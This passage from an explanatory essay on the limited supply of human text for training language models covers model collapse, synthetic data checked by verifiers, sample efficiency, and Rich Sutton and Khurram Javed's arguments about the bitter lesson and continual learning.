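Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect researchers call model collapse. The output becomes more uniform and less realistic as the models lose information about what people originally wrote. Information about rare things is the most likely to be lost. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in a human corpus is about cormorants, and a model that matches this proportion exactly generates a new corpus of a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about cormorants. If none is, a model trained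 only on the new corpus can't learn about cormorants, and neither can its successors. The same loss can happen with real corpora because, although they are much larger, they also contain much rarer things.

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that collapse occurs when synthetic text replaces the human text, but not when it is added to the human text. In the example, a developer who keeps the original thousand sentences and adds a thousand synthetic ones per generation will have 11,000 after ten generations, including the original sentence about cormorants.

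Developers can meet this condition with their copies of the old web. The Next Web reports that AI companies have been buying second-hand books to get text from before 2022, when machine-written text became common. The condition is harder to meet for newer human writing, which is mixed with model output. Models can also avoid collapse without improving. Villalobos and colleagues cite work in which repeated training on synthetic text brought diminishing returns or made models worse, although mixing in human text reduced the problem.

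### Turning compute into data

Synthetic data have worked best where a program can check them. AlphaZero produced its own training games, and the rules determined the winner. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes reinforcement learning on language models as a way of making synthetic data. The developer uses compute to generate many attempts at a problem, a verifier picks out the correct ones, and the model learns to predict these much as it learned to predict web text.

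If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will produce about ten correct solutions to learn from. With a million such problems and 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write 5 trillion tokens and keep the 50 billion in correct solutions, so most of the compute would go to failed attempts. If the model could solve a problem only once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts would almost certainly produce no correct solutions. Patel concludes that developers also need huge numbers of examples from human experts, to make correct solutions likely enough to find.

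Of the remedies for the shortage, this method best fits Sutton's description of search and learning, because more compute directly produces more training data. It produced DeepSeek's gains in competition mathematics. It is much less clear how to produce reliable data this way for history, law or conversation, where no program can tell a good answer from a plausible one.

### Evidence from OpenAI's loss

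OpenAI's loss fell sharply during 2026, so the shortage of text had not yet stopped progress in pretraining. But OpenAI does not disclose how much text it trained on or what kind. The improvement could have come from text that earlier models had not used, from repetition, from synthetic data, or from training methods that learn more from the same tokens.

The test set also consists of code. Programs can check code automatically by running it, so developers can produce good synthetic code more easily than good synthetic prose. Loss could therefore keep falling on code while levelling off on everything else. To show whether the limit is near, OpenAI would also need to publish losses on ordinary human writing and the amount of human text in each training run.

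Pachocki expects AI systems to speed up research on pretraining itself, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Better methods could postpone the shortage of human text if they needed less text as well as less compute. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which nearly matches the growth in training sets. But nobody knows how much of that saving came from using less text.

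### How much people learn from

In his essay, Patel argues that developers have made little clear progress on sample efficiency, or how much data a learner needs to become competent at something. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 75,000 times as many. Patel estimates that the newest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as many as a person takes in. He finds the same gap in driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice.

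One reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store a brain's connections, since it holds about 3 gigabytes while the largest models take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome takes up less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning within a lifetime.

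Another reply is that children also learn from everything they see and touch. Patel accepts that this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but notes that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This evidence is limited, because blind and deaf people still learn through their other senses, and no one grows up without any. If sensory data count, the gap in training data between a person and Llama 3.1 405B could be as small as a factor of 150.

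The third reply is that larger networks need less text, and a brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, while a leading model has about 5 trillion weights. Patel says that by the Chinchilla formula, even infinitely many weights would cut the text needed for a given loss only about tenfold. In the worked example with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the reduction is about 6.7-fold. The avoidable loss there was 0.713, half from the limited network and half from the limited text. An unlimited network would add no loss of its own, so 3 billion tokens would be enough to reach the same total. If people are thousands of times more efficient, making current networks larger will not close the gap. However, the formula describes one family of networks trained in one way, and a different training method could have different constants.

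Patel thinks language models can succeed commercially despite this inefficiency, because companies can spread the cost of one enormous training run over billions of conversations, and many office tasks are common enough for developers to train on them in advance. He thinks the inefficiency matters more for work that regularly produces unfamiliar problems, such as software engineering. He also takes the short lag between closed and open models, about four months by Epoch's estimate, as a sign that data drive most progress. Competitors can train on outputs collected through a model's public interface, but they can't copy its developer's training tricks that way.

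### Sutton's verdict

Sutton thinks language models will eventually be overtaken because they depend on human text. In 2025 he told Patel that they will scale with computation "up to the limits of the Internet", and that they perform better as developers put in more human knowledge, which "feels good". He argued in his 2019 essay that built-in knowledge helps and satisfies researchers in the same way at first, but later holds them back. If systems that learn from their own experience overtake language models, he would count that as another instance of the bitter lesson.

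He repeated this in August 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he was interviewed with Javed, his former student. He called language models both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed enormous scaling and then the finite internet began to limit them. He called synthetic data "just a big mistake" because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any system that learns about it. A program that generates data is small by comparison, so its data will be wrong in ways that matter. It can't supply what another person is thinking, for example, or how a particular robot's motors will wear.

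Javed objected that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested using the loss to decide. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Someone would have to work out how to simulate this before a network could learn it from synthetic data, whereas the drone could learn it by flying. When Huang pointed out that self-driving companies train successfully in simulation, he replied that their engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against the real world. He argued that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

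Automated systems that choose training data weaken the point about engineers, though people would still set the target. The Next Web notes that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Sutton seems to agree. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he credits AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a program checks, and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery, because they can test what they generate. He therefore objects to data that nothing outside the model has tested, which includes most rewritten web text but not the output of reinforcement learning with a good verifier.

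In the 2025 interview, Patel replied that pretraining could be the starting point for learning from experience, because a model that has learned from text gets some answers right, and those can be reinforced. Sutton rejected this, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at something a learner can later check, and that predicting text provides no standard for whether a statement was the right one to make. He granted that in every case of the bitter lesson, researchers could have started from human knowledge and then scaled up. But he said this had always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that this was because people became attached to the human knowledge.

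Reinforcement learning with checkable answers supplies at least part of the standard Sutton wanted, and it has worked on top of pretraining. By August 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. Current models can't simply keep learning, because updating the weights on one new example at a time damages what they already know, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved if the model learns a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely change, and keeps adding new randomly initialised units.

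Javed does not think anyone could apply these methods to an existing language model. A developer would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while learning from text. Its early training could still be next-token prediction. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue this approach, so they also have a commercial interest in the argument. Sutton admitted that he knew of no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this to models built from concepts the system had discovered for itself.
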